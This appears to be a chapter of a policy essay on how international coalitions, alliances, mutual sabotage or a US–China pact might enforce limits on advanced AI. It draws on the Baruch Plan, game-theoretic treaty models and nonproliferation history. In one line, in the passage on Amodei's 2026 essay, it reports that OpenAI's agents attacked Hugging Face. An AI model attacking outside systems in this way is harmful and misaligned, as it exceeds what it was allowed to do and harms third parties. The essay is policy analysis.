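People had a version of this debate at the start of the nuclear age. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to a United Nations commission. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity and license the rest. Only the Authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives, because it would have to know more than anyone else to recognise cheating. Inspection would also be simpler, since any dangerous plant managed by anyone else would automatically be a violation.

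Baruch called punishment the "very heart" of the matter. He estimated that a country seizing one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, and he thought this left too little time for debate. He therefore wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the punishment of a violator. An AI coalition facing the three-day training run described earlier would have less than a hundredth of the 12 months Baruch estimated.

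Bernard Baruch did not say whose armed forces would punish violators of his 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy. Only the United States had atomic bombs then, and it offered to stop making them and dispose of its stock only after the system of controls and punishments was working. The plan would have led to a shared authority, but until then the United States would in practice have been the dominant power.

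The Soviet Union's representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A telegram from the American embassy in Moscow (Smith, 1946) describes his proposed agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. Each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first, which was Hobbes's problem. Time magazine reported that delegates privately called Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic".

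The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a better clause. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. American negotiators kept the ban on vetoes in their later recommendations. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the recommendations added that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence, which would have let them act without the Security Council. The commission endorsed the recommendations in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but they never took effect.

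The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the Americans should use their monopoly on the atomic bomb before it ended. The Spectator (1947) reported that he called resolutions outlawing the bomb "futile". He believed that inspectors might prevent countries from making bombs in peacetime, but that in wartime only a world government with a monopoly of major weapons could do so. The same worry applies to an AI halt, because two members at war would hardly let each other's inspectors stay.

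Russell wanted a world government formed under threat. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, quotes a speech of December 1947 in which he imagined an alliance telling the Soviet Union that "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He thought then that the Soviets would probably give in, but by May 1948 he was writing privately that he did not expect them to yield without war. That November he said that the Western Alliance "must impose itself upon the whole world" and remain uniquely powerful until people had learned to live as one community.

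In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, both Perkins and Blitz defend Russell against the charge that he simply wanted to attack. His threat was conditional, and he meant it to prevent a later and worse war. The world government he proposed would have controlled armaments and war, but the Soviet Union could have remained socialist. In 1945 he had also set four conditions for using force: the other state must have refused all peaceful persuasion, the war must be winnable without exhausting everyone, the world government must be democratic, and its purpose must be to make war less likely. These conditions are as careful as those in the MIRI draft, but Russell's plan still involved one alliance using a temporary lead to settle the world's future, which is very close to a pivotal act. The lead lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949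 and a short, easily winnable war was no longer possible.

Blitz explains that Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but would have invited the Soviet Union to join and gone ahead without it if it refused. In a 1947 article quoted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), Einstein said no member should be allowed to leave, and accepted that this created a risk of civil war. So a world government would still have to deal with a powerful member that wanted to leave.

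The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr rejected this approach. In *World Community and World Government*, an essay reprinted in 2021, he argues that governments depend on an existing community, which they can improve but not create, because communities grow from mutual trust and things such as a common language. In another essay, reprinted by Providence (2017), he criticises planners who imagine a central pool of power "without asking what tributaries are to fill the pool". A world police force would need soldiers and money from the same states whose rivalry it was supposed to end. Robin Lovin, a scholar of Christian ethics, cites Niebuhr's remark that much of the enthusiasm for world government was "explicitly anti-Russian".

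Niebuhr's argument is good against a world government that states create by signing a constitution. It is weaker against a hegemon, which already has its own taxes and soldiers, and against a treaty with one narrow purpose, which needs less trust than a government does. It doesn't rule out conquest, since many nations began by conquest and became communities later. People who accept Niebuhr's view should expect existing great powers to enforce any AI limit. The remaining question is whether there has to be only one such power.

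### Two states that split the bill

Suppose that enforcing a worldwide limit costs 100 a year. Country A would gain 80 from it, country B would gain 70, and every other country would gain 5. Neither A nor B would pay for it alone, because A would lose 20 and B would lose 30. But if A pays 55 and B pays 45, each is 25 better off:

A: 80 − 55 = 25, and B: 70 − 45 = 25.

Neither state needs a ruler to make it pay. If A stopped paying, B would not carry on alone, so A would lose its gain of 25, and the same applies to B. Snidal used formal models to show in 1985 that a small group can support cooperation that no single member would pay for. A hegemon's decline may even help. If A had once gained 120 and B only 30, A would have paid the whole cost of 100 and kept 20, while B kept 30 without paying. When both pay, they share the cost more fairly and may be able to afford more inspections than one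 state would have bought.

Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought Snidal's argument for this was unsound but reached a similar conclusion with a different model. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a study of how the major economies manage financial crises, uses the term "group hegemon" for several great powers that do a hegemon's job together. It adds that, besides power, the group needs an institution to shape its members' behaviour.

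Stone and colleagues describe hegemonic stability theory as largely discredited, because the evidence for it is poor and even its popularisers doubted its foundations. Their own model gives some reason to prefer near-equals to a single dominant power. When a benefit reaches everyone, the only way to punish a non-contributor is to stop providing the benefit, so the leading state must be willing to stop. In the example, A's threat to stop if B does not pay is believable because A would lose money by continuing alone. If A gained 120, B would know that A would continue anyway, and B would pay nothing.

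These figures assume that the enforcers care about money. A government that expected a hostile superintelligence to kill everyone would pay almost anything to prevent it, so it would be held back by its inability to make the other great power stop, not by the cost of inspectors. The example also understates the effect of B leaving. A would lose B's 45 and would also have to watch B, which has more chips than anyone else outside the regime. Ten small countries could replace some of the money by paying 3 each, but they could not inspect or threaten B.

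### Treaties that enforce themselves

Two states may be able to fund enforcement, but the limit has to cover nearly everybody. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett, who studies environmental agreements, defined a treaty as self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that such treaties usually either have few members or achieve little beyond what their members would have done anyway.

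As a simplified example, suppose there are 20 identical countries. Each one that limits its AI gives up 10 and makes all 20 safer, which is worth 4 to each of them. If all 20 joined a treaty to do this, each would be 70 better off. But three members are enough to make the treaty worth keeping, because each gets 12 and gives up 10. A fourth country would get 16 − 10 = 6 by joining but 12 by staying out, so the treaty stays at three members. It also survives, because if one of the three left, the other two would get only 8 each for giving up 10 and would stop limiting their AI.

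Barrett's remedy is to change what outsiders receive. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Barrett credits this threat with much of the treaty's success, and every UN member has since joined. In the example, suppose members withhold AI chips worth 15 from each outsider and lose nothing by doing so. An outsider would now gain 9 by joining, however many countries had already joined, and a member would lose 9 by leaving. All 20 countries would join without a hegemon having to force them.

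MIRI proposes something similar. Members could use the coalition's computers for beneficial work, and richer members would help poorer ones with costs. Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-member countries, so that companies there could not undercut members' companies by ignoring the coalition's rules. The approach works only if the chip suppliers cooperate, but they are in only a few countries. Together, the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would control nearly all the necessary machines and factories.

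Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* describes how critics of hegemonic stability theory questioned whether free trade is a public good, since states can shut others out of it. Excludability also matters for AI limits. A coalition can't exclude outsiders from the safety it provides, but it can stop them from buying chips, which makes membership much easier to sustain. However, chip suppliers would lose customers and might lobby to end the restrictions.

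Stone and colleagues find that the more a leading state demands, the fewer states will usually take part. In their model, a very strong leader prefers a small group whose members each do a great deal, while a weaker leader gathers a larger group that does less. An AI halt needs both wide membership and strict rules, so a hegemon in this model would leave some states outside and would still have to threaten them.

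### How much the future has to matter

Even a treaty that benefits every member gives each a reason to cheat if cheating in secret pays better. Game theorists study this with a repeated game. Each year two governments decide whether to keep to the limit or break it, and their payoffs depend on both decisions:

- *R*, the reward, is what each gets in a year when both comply.
- *T*, the temptation, is what a government gets if it cheats while the other complies.
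- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets in a year when both race.
- *δ* (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year.

Suppose each complies until the other cheats, and races ever after. A government that always complies gets *R* every year, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. One that cheats gets *T* now and *P* every year afterwards, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Complying is at least as good when:

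*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Governments that give next year at least half as much weight as this year can keep the agreement without a dominant power to enforce it. Keohane used similar reasoning to argue that cooperation can outlast the hegemon that began it.

Superintelligence changes the result because the gain from cheating may be enormous. If *T* is 100, the formula requires *δ* to be at least 97/99, or about 0.98, which few governments would reach. *δ* also has to account for the chance that the treaty ends for some other reason. In the earlier example, the United States and China each had a 2 per cent chance of leaving in any year, so *δ* could not exceed 0.96 even for a perfectly patient government.

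A defector wins the prize only if nobody stops it first. Suppose the others stop a defector in time 90 per cent of the time, and it then gets *P*. The expected temptation is:

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9

The required weight on the future falls to 7.9/9.9, or 0.80. If the others succeed 97 per cent of the time, the expected temptation is 3.97 and the required weight is 0.33.

The formula also assumes that the others can punish a government that has won, which is doubtful if the winner has a superintelligence. The last column of the table instead assumes that nobody dares to retaliate, so a winner receives 100 and then keeps getting 3 a year.

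| Chance of stopping a defector in time | Expected temptation | Weight on the future needed | Weight needed if a winner escapes punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0.98 | No weight is enough |
| 50% | 50.5 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 10.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 97% | 3.97 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 98% | 2.98 | None | None |

If the other states can stop most defectors, it hardly matters whether they could punish one that succeeded. When the chance of stopping a defector is 98 per cent, cheating is worth less than complying, even to a government that doesn't care about the future at all. Defenders of the hegemon claim are right that the threat of later punishment cannot deter a state from seeking a decisive prize, but a high chance of being stopped can. Several states could provide this if they controlled chips and shared intelligence.

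Faster detection does not always help. Stone and colleagues model institutions as investments that speed up their game, so that members notice and punish cheating sooner. If cheating yields a little each month, as breaking a trade agreement does, a government caught after one month gains less than one caught after a year. But if cheating wins a decisive prize all at once, catching the defector the day after it succeeds does not help.

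A government's temptation to build superintelligence also depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. If it thinks an attempt has an even chance of winning 100 and an even chance of a catastrophe worth −100, its expected gain is 0, and it will comply even if nobody could stop it. Two governments that both believed this would not need a hegemon or much enforcement. The hardest case is when one government thinks superintelligence is powerful but safe and the other thinks it is powerful and deadly.

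The model is also weak support for a treaty because it doesn't predict whether rivals will cooperate or race. In the model, cooperation can last once both sides expect it, but racing every year is equally stable if each expects the other to race. A hegemon could settle everyone's expectations by announcing what it will do, whereas rivals have to build them through negotiation and inspection.

### What rivals achieved with nuclear weapons

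The best test of enforcement without a single dominant power is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, which Bostrom attributes partly to international treaties and other efforts against proliferation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has outlasted the Soviet Union, one of the two rivals that wrote most of it.

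Although they were rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, they joined other exporters in restricting the sale of nuclear technology. In 1977 a Soviet satellite detected what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, the United States confirmed the finding with its own satellites, and pressure from several Western governments led South Africa to abandon the test. South Africa still built six bombs in secret, which it later dismantled.

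The nonproliferation system worked for decades without any power above both the United States and the Soviet Union, and neither could command the other. A defender of the hegemon claim could reply that each acted as a hegemon over its own allies, which is largely true. American pressure ended weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, the Soviet Union kept control of the warheads it placed in Eastern Europe, and many of the states that gave up the bomb did so under a stronger state's protection.

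It also leaked. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all obtained nuclear weapons or tested a device after the treaty came into force, which is four countries in 56 years. If an AI halt leaked at random at the same average rate, the chance that it would last 30 years without a single leak would be:

e^(−30 × 4/56) ≈ 12 per cent

For a ten-year halt, the chance would be about 49 per cent. An AI coalition might do better, because it would have tighter control over supplies and be more willing to use force. It might also do worse, because the computation needed for a dangerous model would keep falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same. MIRI wants at least as many states to join its agreement as joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

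An AI halt would require the United States and China both to keep dangerous AI from others and to give it up themselves. The nuclear record is good evidence that rivals can do the first, but poor evidence that they can do the second. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, and asked them only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. The superpowers then built up their arsenals to a peak of about 70,000 warheads. They later made large cuts, but Bostrom observes that several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, although everyone accepted that the danger was real.

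### When a leading member defects

The claim that lasting enforcement needs a single dominant power is most plausible when the leading states disagree about the danger, or when dangerous AI no longer needs many chips. If only one great power feared superintelligence, it would have no partner in stopping it and would have to dominate the rest or give up. If a home computer were enough to train dangerous AI, controlling a few chip factories would not prevent it. Every government would have to police its own people, and the two founders of a coalition might not be able to force a large country to do so. While both great powers fear superintelligence and training it takes thousands of chips, enforcement against almost all other countries does not need a single dominant power. Two or a few states could pay for it, attract most countries by controlling chips, and stop most of the rest.

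The leading members of a coalition could not reliably stop each other. Each would have its own chips, engineers and nuclear weapons, and would know how the inspections worked. If the coalition could stop 97 per cent of attempts to cheat by small states but only half of those by the United States or China, a small state would need a weight on the future of 0.33 to comply, and a leading one would need at least 0.96. MIRI expects other members to try to sabotage a member that dashed for superintelligence. It also concedes that if they had their own hardware and doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and join the race. The agreement would then fail among its most powerful members, and no voting rule or inspection schedule could prevent that. Only their own fear of superintelligence, or of each other's response, would keep them in.

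A hegemon would remove this danger because it would have no equal. Without a rival to beat, it would also have less reason to hurry and might treat superintelligence more carefully than two competitors would. But it would also be a leading member, and it could enforce a halt on everyone else while building a superintelligence for itself. Nobody could stop it, so the table's row for a zero chance of being stopped would apply to it permanently.

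## Where alliances, mutual sabotage and a two-power pact fall

Most of what governments are doing or discussing lies between a lone laboratory acting by itself and a treaty that nearly every state has joined. An alliance of democracies might try to get so far ahead in AI that it could set terms for everyone else. Rival powers might restrain one another by threatening sabotage, without signing anything. A group of countries might control who can buy chips, or the United States and China might agree on limits and impose them on the rest of the world. All four raise the same questions as a pivotal act or a treaty: who decides, under what rule, with whose consent, who checks them, and how the arrangement ends.

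### A bloc that wins first and negotiates afterwards

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed such an alliance, which he called an "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, quotes the main passage. In it, a coalition of democracies secures its chip supply, scales up AI quickly and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition uses AI to gain military superiority (Amodei's "stick") and offers to share the benefits of AI with any country that supports its strategy (his "carrot"). Eventually its worst adversaries are better off if they "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

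Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union dissolved and democracies had no serious rival. He compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. That comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because India took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water.

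The governments of the bloc would decide, and the strongest would have the most say. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. Outsiders would know roughly what the bloc wanted from them, but the bloc could change its terms after winning. Members would consent by joining, while an adversary would consent only as Hobbes's defeated people consent to a conqueror. Courts and voters in the member countries could check their own governments, which is an advantage over a laboratory, but they would not do so on behalf of outsiders. The 2024 passage gives no date or condition for ending the arrangement, and the word "eternal" suggests that Amodei hoped it would not end.

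Amodei's proposal is close to a pivotal act by several governments. It also resembles Russell's plan for an alliance that would impose a world government, although Amodei relied more on rewards and did not propose threatening war.

Tegmark objects that the alliance would lose control of its own AI before it could use it. He calls the contest a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody knows how to control AGI, both sides lose when either one builds it. An American sprint would almost guarantee a Chinese one, and both would neglect safety. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling such a system.

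A commenter on the essay thought the disagreement was about a different risk. The commenter guessed that Amodei put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent, but the chance of permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody acted to prevent it, at 50 to 75 per cent. If racing cut the risk of permanent authoritarian rule from 60 to 30 per cent and raised the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 25 per cent, it would remove 30 points of one risk and add 15 of the other. Racing would then be the better choice for anyone who thought permanent authoritarian rule more than half as bad as extinction. If racing raised the risk of catastrophe to 90 per cent, which is nearer to Tegmark's view, it would add 80 points and be worthwhile only if authoritarian rule were far worse than extinction.

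### What Amodei asks for now

Amodei has since changed his mind about speed. At the start of 2026 he still thought that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, because authoritarian countries would simply carry on. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

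1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

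The bloc would therefore restrain itself, which the 2024 version did not require. But as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the argument, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei thinks one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain only about six months. The United States would have to lengthen its lead to get the time he wants, which helps to explain why he asks for a slowdown and tighter export controls in the same essay.

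He urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he expects a wider lead over the next three to five years to leave more room to negotiate limits later. He would start with narrow agreements, such as testing powerful models before release and banning AI help with biological weapons. An agreed speed limit on AI that improves itself might follow. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the Noahpinion blog, also recommends extending the American lead, partly for bargaining power.

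China's government did not take the essay as an invitation. Its foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to bring China to a mutual agreement. An agreement signed under that pressure would be legally valid, but China would have a reason to leave as soon as the pressure eased.

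In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed American legislation that would include speed limits. If such laws passed, the bloc's rules would apply to its own companies before anyone else's, but its leading members would still be free to build more capable AI than any outsider.

The plan could also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Export controls can widen a lead, but they also give the other side reason to think it has little time left.

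### Restraint by threat of sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this reaction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

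Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start with a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI might kill everyone if it doesn't. Either outcome endangers the watching state, so it has reason to sabotage the project, and the rival, expecting this, has reason not to start. Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference with training, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the great powers were already in this position. They wanted governments to make it more stable by explaining to one another how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and getting better at inspecting each other's projects.

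Under MAIM, each power would decide for itself when to attack. The powers would have no common rule unless they negotiated one, and nobody would have consented to the arrangement. The victim's ability to retaliate would be the check on a reckless attacker, which restrains two nuclear powers but does little to protect a country with neither nuclear weapons nor good hackers. The arrangement would last only as long as each side could still sabotage the other's computers.

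Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons and doubted that sabotage would delay a determined state for long. They pointed out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas progress towards superintelligence is hard to see from outside. Nuclear retaliation also follows an attack, while an AI saboteur would have to act before any harm occurred, on disputed evidence. If each successful act of sabotage delayed a project by three months, holding it back for ten years would take 40 such acts, and the victim would improve its defences after every one.

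Detection errors could be just as serious. Suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. An intelligence agency recognises a real bid 80 per cent of the time and mistakes a harmless project for one 10 per cent of the time. On average it will flag 0.8 real bids and 1.9 harmless projects, so if every flagged project were attacked, about 70 per cent of the targets would be harmless. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made a similar complaint about how little spies can observe. Chips and power lines are visible from outside, but algorithmic improvements are not.

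David Abecassis, one of the drafters of the MIRI treaty, argued that for MAIM to work as deterrence, states must know which act will bring an attack, believe the attack will come, and see that rivals are staying on the safe side of the line. He thought MAIM's line, roughly the point at which AI takes over AI research, was too vague and too close to the danger. An earlier line that others could measure would work better, and the treaty's limits on chips and training runs are such lines.

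Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They accepted that deterrence would be imperfect but argued that it did not need perfect information, and that governments could make the lines clearer by talking to one another. They also thought the critics had offered no better alternative, since a treaty would need the same intelligence about secret projects and somebody willing to act on it. Their argument against a treaty only partly succeeds. A treaty does need enforcement, but its inspectors can enter a member's data centres and ask for records, so its members would make fewer mistakes than states that rely on spies.

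The MIRI draft and MAIM are more alike than their supporters sometimes suggest. The MIRI draft lets any member attack on its own evidence, so without the draft's Executive Council, inspectors and common limits, it would be very similar to MAIM.

### A club that controls the supply

The United States already leads a group that could control who gets advanced chips. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to protect AI supply chains, from minerals to finished processors. Accounts of the first members differ. VOA names five partners that signed the founding declaration with the United States, the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine members including the United States, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* counts eleven signatories. The group has since grown, and the European Commission joined on behalf of the EU in June 2026 (*Commission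 signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 adds a common approach to security. The United States signed it with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA, the signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could endanger national security, and to protect the ports, energy systems and computer networks the industry depends on. They also call for coordinated action against economic coercion and "non-market policies", a phrase Washington often uses about China.

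Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, did not sign. Taiwan is a guest of Pax Silica, and Elcano lists the Netherlands as a member. A club that wanted to cut off a defector would need both governments to take part.

This group would be very useful to an enforcer of AI limits, but it enforces none. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed another Pax Silica declaration in June 2026, which favours policies for growth over strict regulation of AI. The members are protecting their access to AI and keeping some of its inputs from others, but they have not agreed to build less of it.

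Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries by ideology or forming "closed, exclusive groupings". When it launched Pax Silica, the State Department had said that it wanted to reduce members' dependence on suppliers who might coerce them, and that it did not mean to isolate any country. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a group formed to protect its members can still leave outsiders unable to buy what they need.

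Unlike a laboratory's AI, though, a supply club can't stop a project that already has its chips, and its targets can look for other sellers. NDTV reports that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and that Washington hurried to make a counter-offer. China has avoided some of the American chips Trump was willing to sell it, in order to develop its own industry. It can also retaliate by restricting rare earths, metals used in precision-guided missiles and drones, and American data centres rely on many Chinese components. These outside pressures restrain the club more than its own procedures do, and they might weaken if its members found other suppliers.

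### Two powers that bind everyone else

A pact between the United States and China would cover about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Korea Times figures. Tegmark thought each country would have its own reasons to ban AI that it could not control, just as each sets safety standards for medicines and aircraft. The two would then have an incentive to collaborate on "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit". In a later comment, he stressed that neither would hold back only because of an agreement with the other, since neither government wants an American or Chinese company to disempower it.

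If he is right, neither side would be much tempted to cheat, but both governments would have to share his view of the danger. In September Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Experts consulted for *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) expected no slowdown deal from that month's summit, and Trump and Xi did not make one.

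If the world's stock of AI chips equalled 10 million H100s, the remaining 10 per cent, held by other countries, would equal a million. At the speed used in the three-day example, those chips working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 42 minutes. The pact would therefore have to apply to countries that took no part in making it.

Those countries could see from a published limit what to avoid, but each founder would have strong reason to watch the other and little reason to listen to Brazil. The Korea Times notes that many middle powers want a say in the standards but lack the computing power to build competing models, so they could not win a voice by threatening to race. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises the wider worry that international restraint tends to concentrate power and centralise AI development, especially if the same regime also decides which projects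 may go ahead.

Spain and Portugal made a two-power pact in 1494, the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the newly found lands outside Europe along a line in the Atlantic. They expected other kingdoms to stay away. Francis I of France is said to have asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him, and French, English and Dutch ships ignored the line once they were strong enough. A two-power AI pact might last longer, because the chip supply is easier to control than the sea, but countries left out of it would have little reason to help it survive.

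The pact could take two very different forms. If the United States and China stopped their own large training runs and let each other inspect, as in the version of the MIRI draft with a two-state council, they would impose on others only what they accepted themselves. They could instead ban everyone else and keep building, which would make them an entente of two. That entente would be more likely to succeed than Amodei's because each country's main rival would be a member.

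### The six arrangements compared

The table lists the arrangements from most to least like a pivotal act, assuming that the two-power pact limits its founders and that the near-universal treaty is the version with a 15-seat council.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What outsiders must do | Who consented | Who checks the enforcer | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single laboratory | Its leaders | Whatever they announce, if anything | Its staff, at most | Nobody, once it succeeds | When it chooses |
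| Bloc with a decisive lead | Member governments, chiefly the strongest | Stop competing and accept shared benefits | Members | Members' courts and voters | When it gives up or loses its lead |
| Mutual sabotage | Each great power alone | Avoid a line that nobody has agreed | Nobody | Rivals that can hit back | When one power can protect its project |
| Supply club | Member governments | Meet its export rules or buy elsewhere | Members | Members' courts; competing suppliers | When members leave or outsiders make their own chips |
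| Two-power pact | Washington and Beijing | Stay below a published limit | Two governments | Each other | When both lift it or either leaves |
| Near-universal treaty | A council with elected seats | Stay below a published limit | Nearly every government | The other members | When the council lifts it or a leading member leaves |

Mutual sabotage is the hardest to place. It has no agreed rule and no consent, so on those two questions it is as bad as the laboratory, and its victims might have less warning than under a bloc. It comes below the bloc in the table because every great power can stop the others and none can dictate what the world does next. Someone who cared mainly about clear rules could reasonably move it to the top, next to the laboratory.

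The supply club does fairly well partly because it attempts so little. It does not use force, and an outsider that objects can buy from Huawei. If its members adopted a limit that applied to everyone, including themselves, the club would become most of a treaty coalition, though without China, whereas if they exempted themselves, it would become the bloc.

Suppose Brazil wanted to train a model about the size of DeepSeek-V3 for its own hospitals, using 10,000 H100s. A laboratory that had carried out a pivotal act might disable the chips. A bloc with a decisive lead might refuse to sell Brazil the chips unless it supported the bloc's strategy. Under MAIM, Brazil would probably go ahead unless a great power misjudged the model's purpose, and under the supply club it could go ahead if it met the security rules. The two-power pact and the near-universal treaty would both forbid the run, and either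 might be enforced by bombing the data centre. Only the treaty would have let Brazil vote on the limit, stand for a seat on the council or ask other members to object.

The number of participants is a poor predictor of these results. A bloc of 30 democracies is far larger than the two-power pact, yet it is closer to a single laboratory acting alone, because it would keep for itself the technology it denied to others. A country outside the bloc, such as Brazil, would face the same choice whether an ultimatum came from 30 governments or one laboratory. The difference is that a member of the bloc might object before the ultimatum was sent.

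A coalition is more likely than a single government to stop a wrongful attack only if its members judge for themselves and have the power to block it. If each of ten members had an independent 20 per cent chance of spotting and blocking such an attack, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. If nine of them followed the strongest, the chance would be 20 per cent, the same as for one government acting alone. In August 1968 the armies of the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria invaded Czechoslovakia to end its reforms. Romania belonged to the same alliance and refused to take part, but it had no veto and could not stop the invasion.
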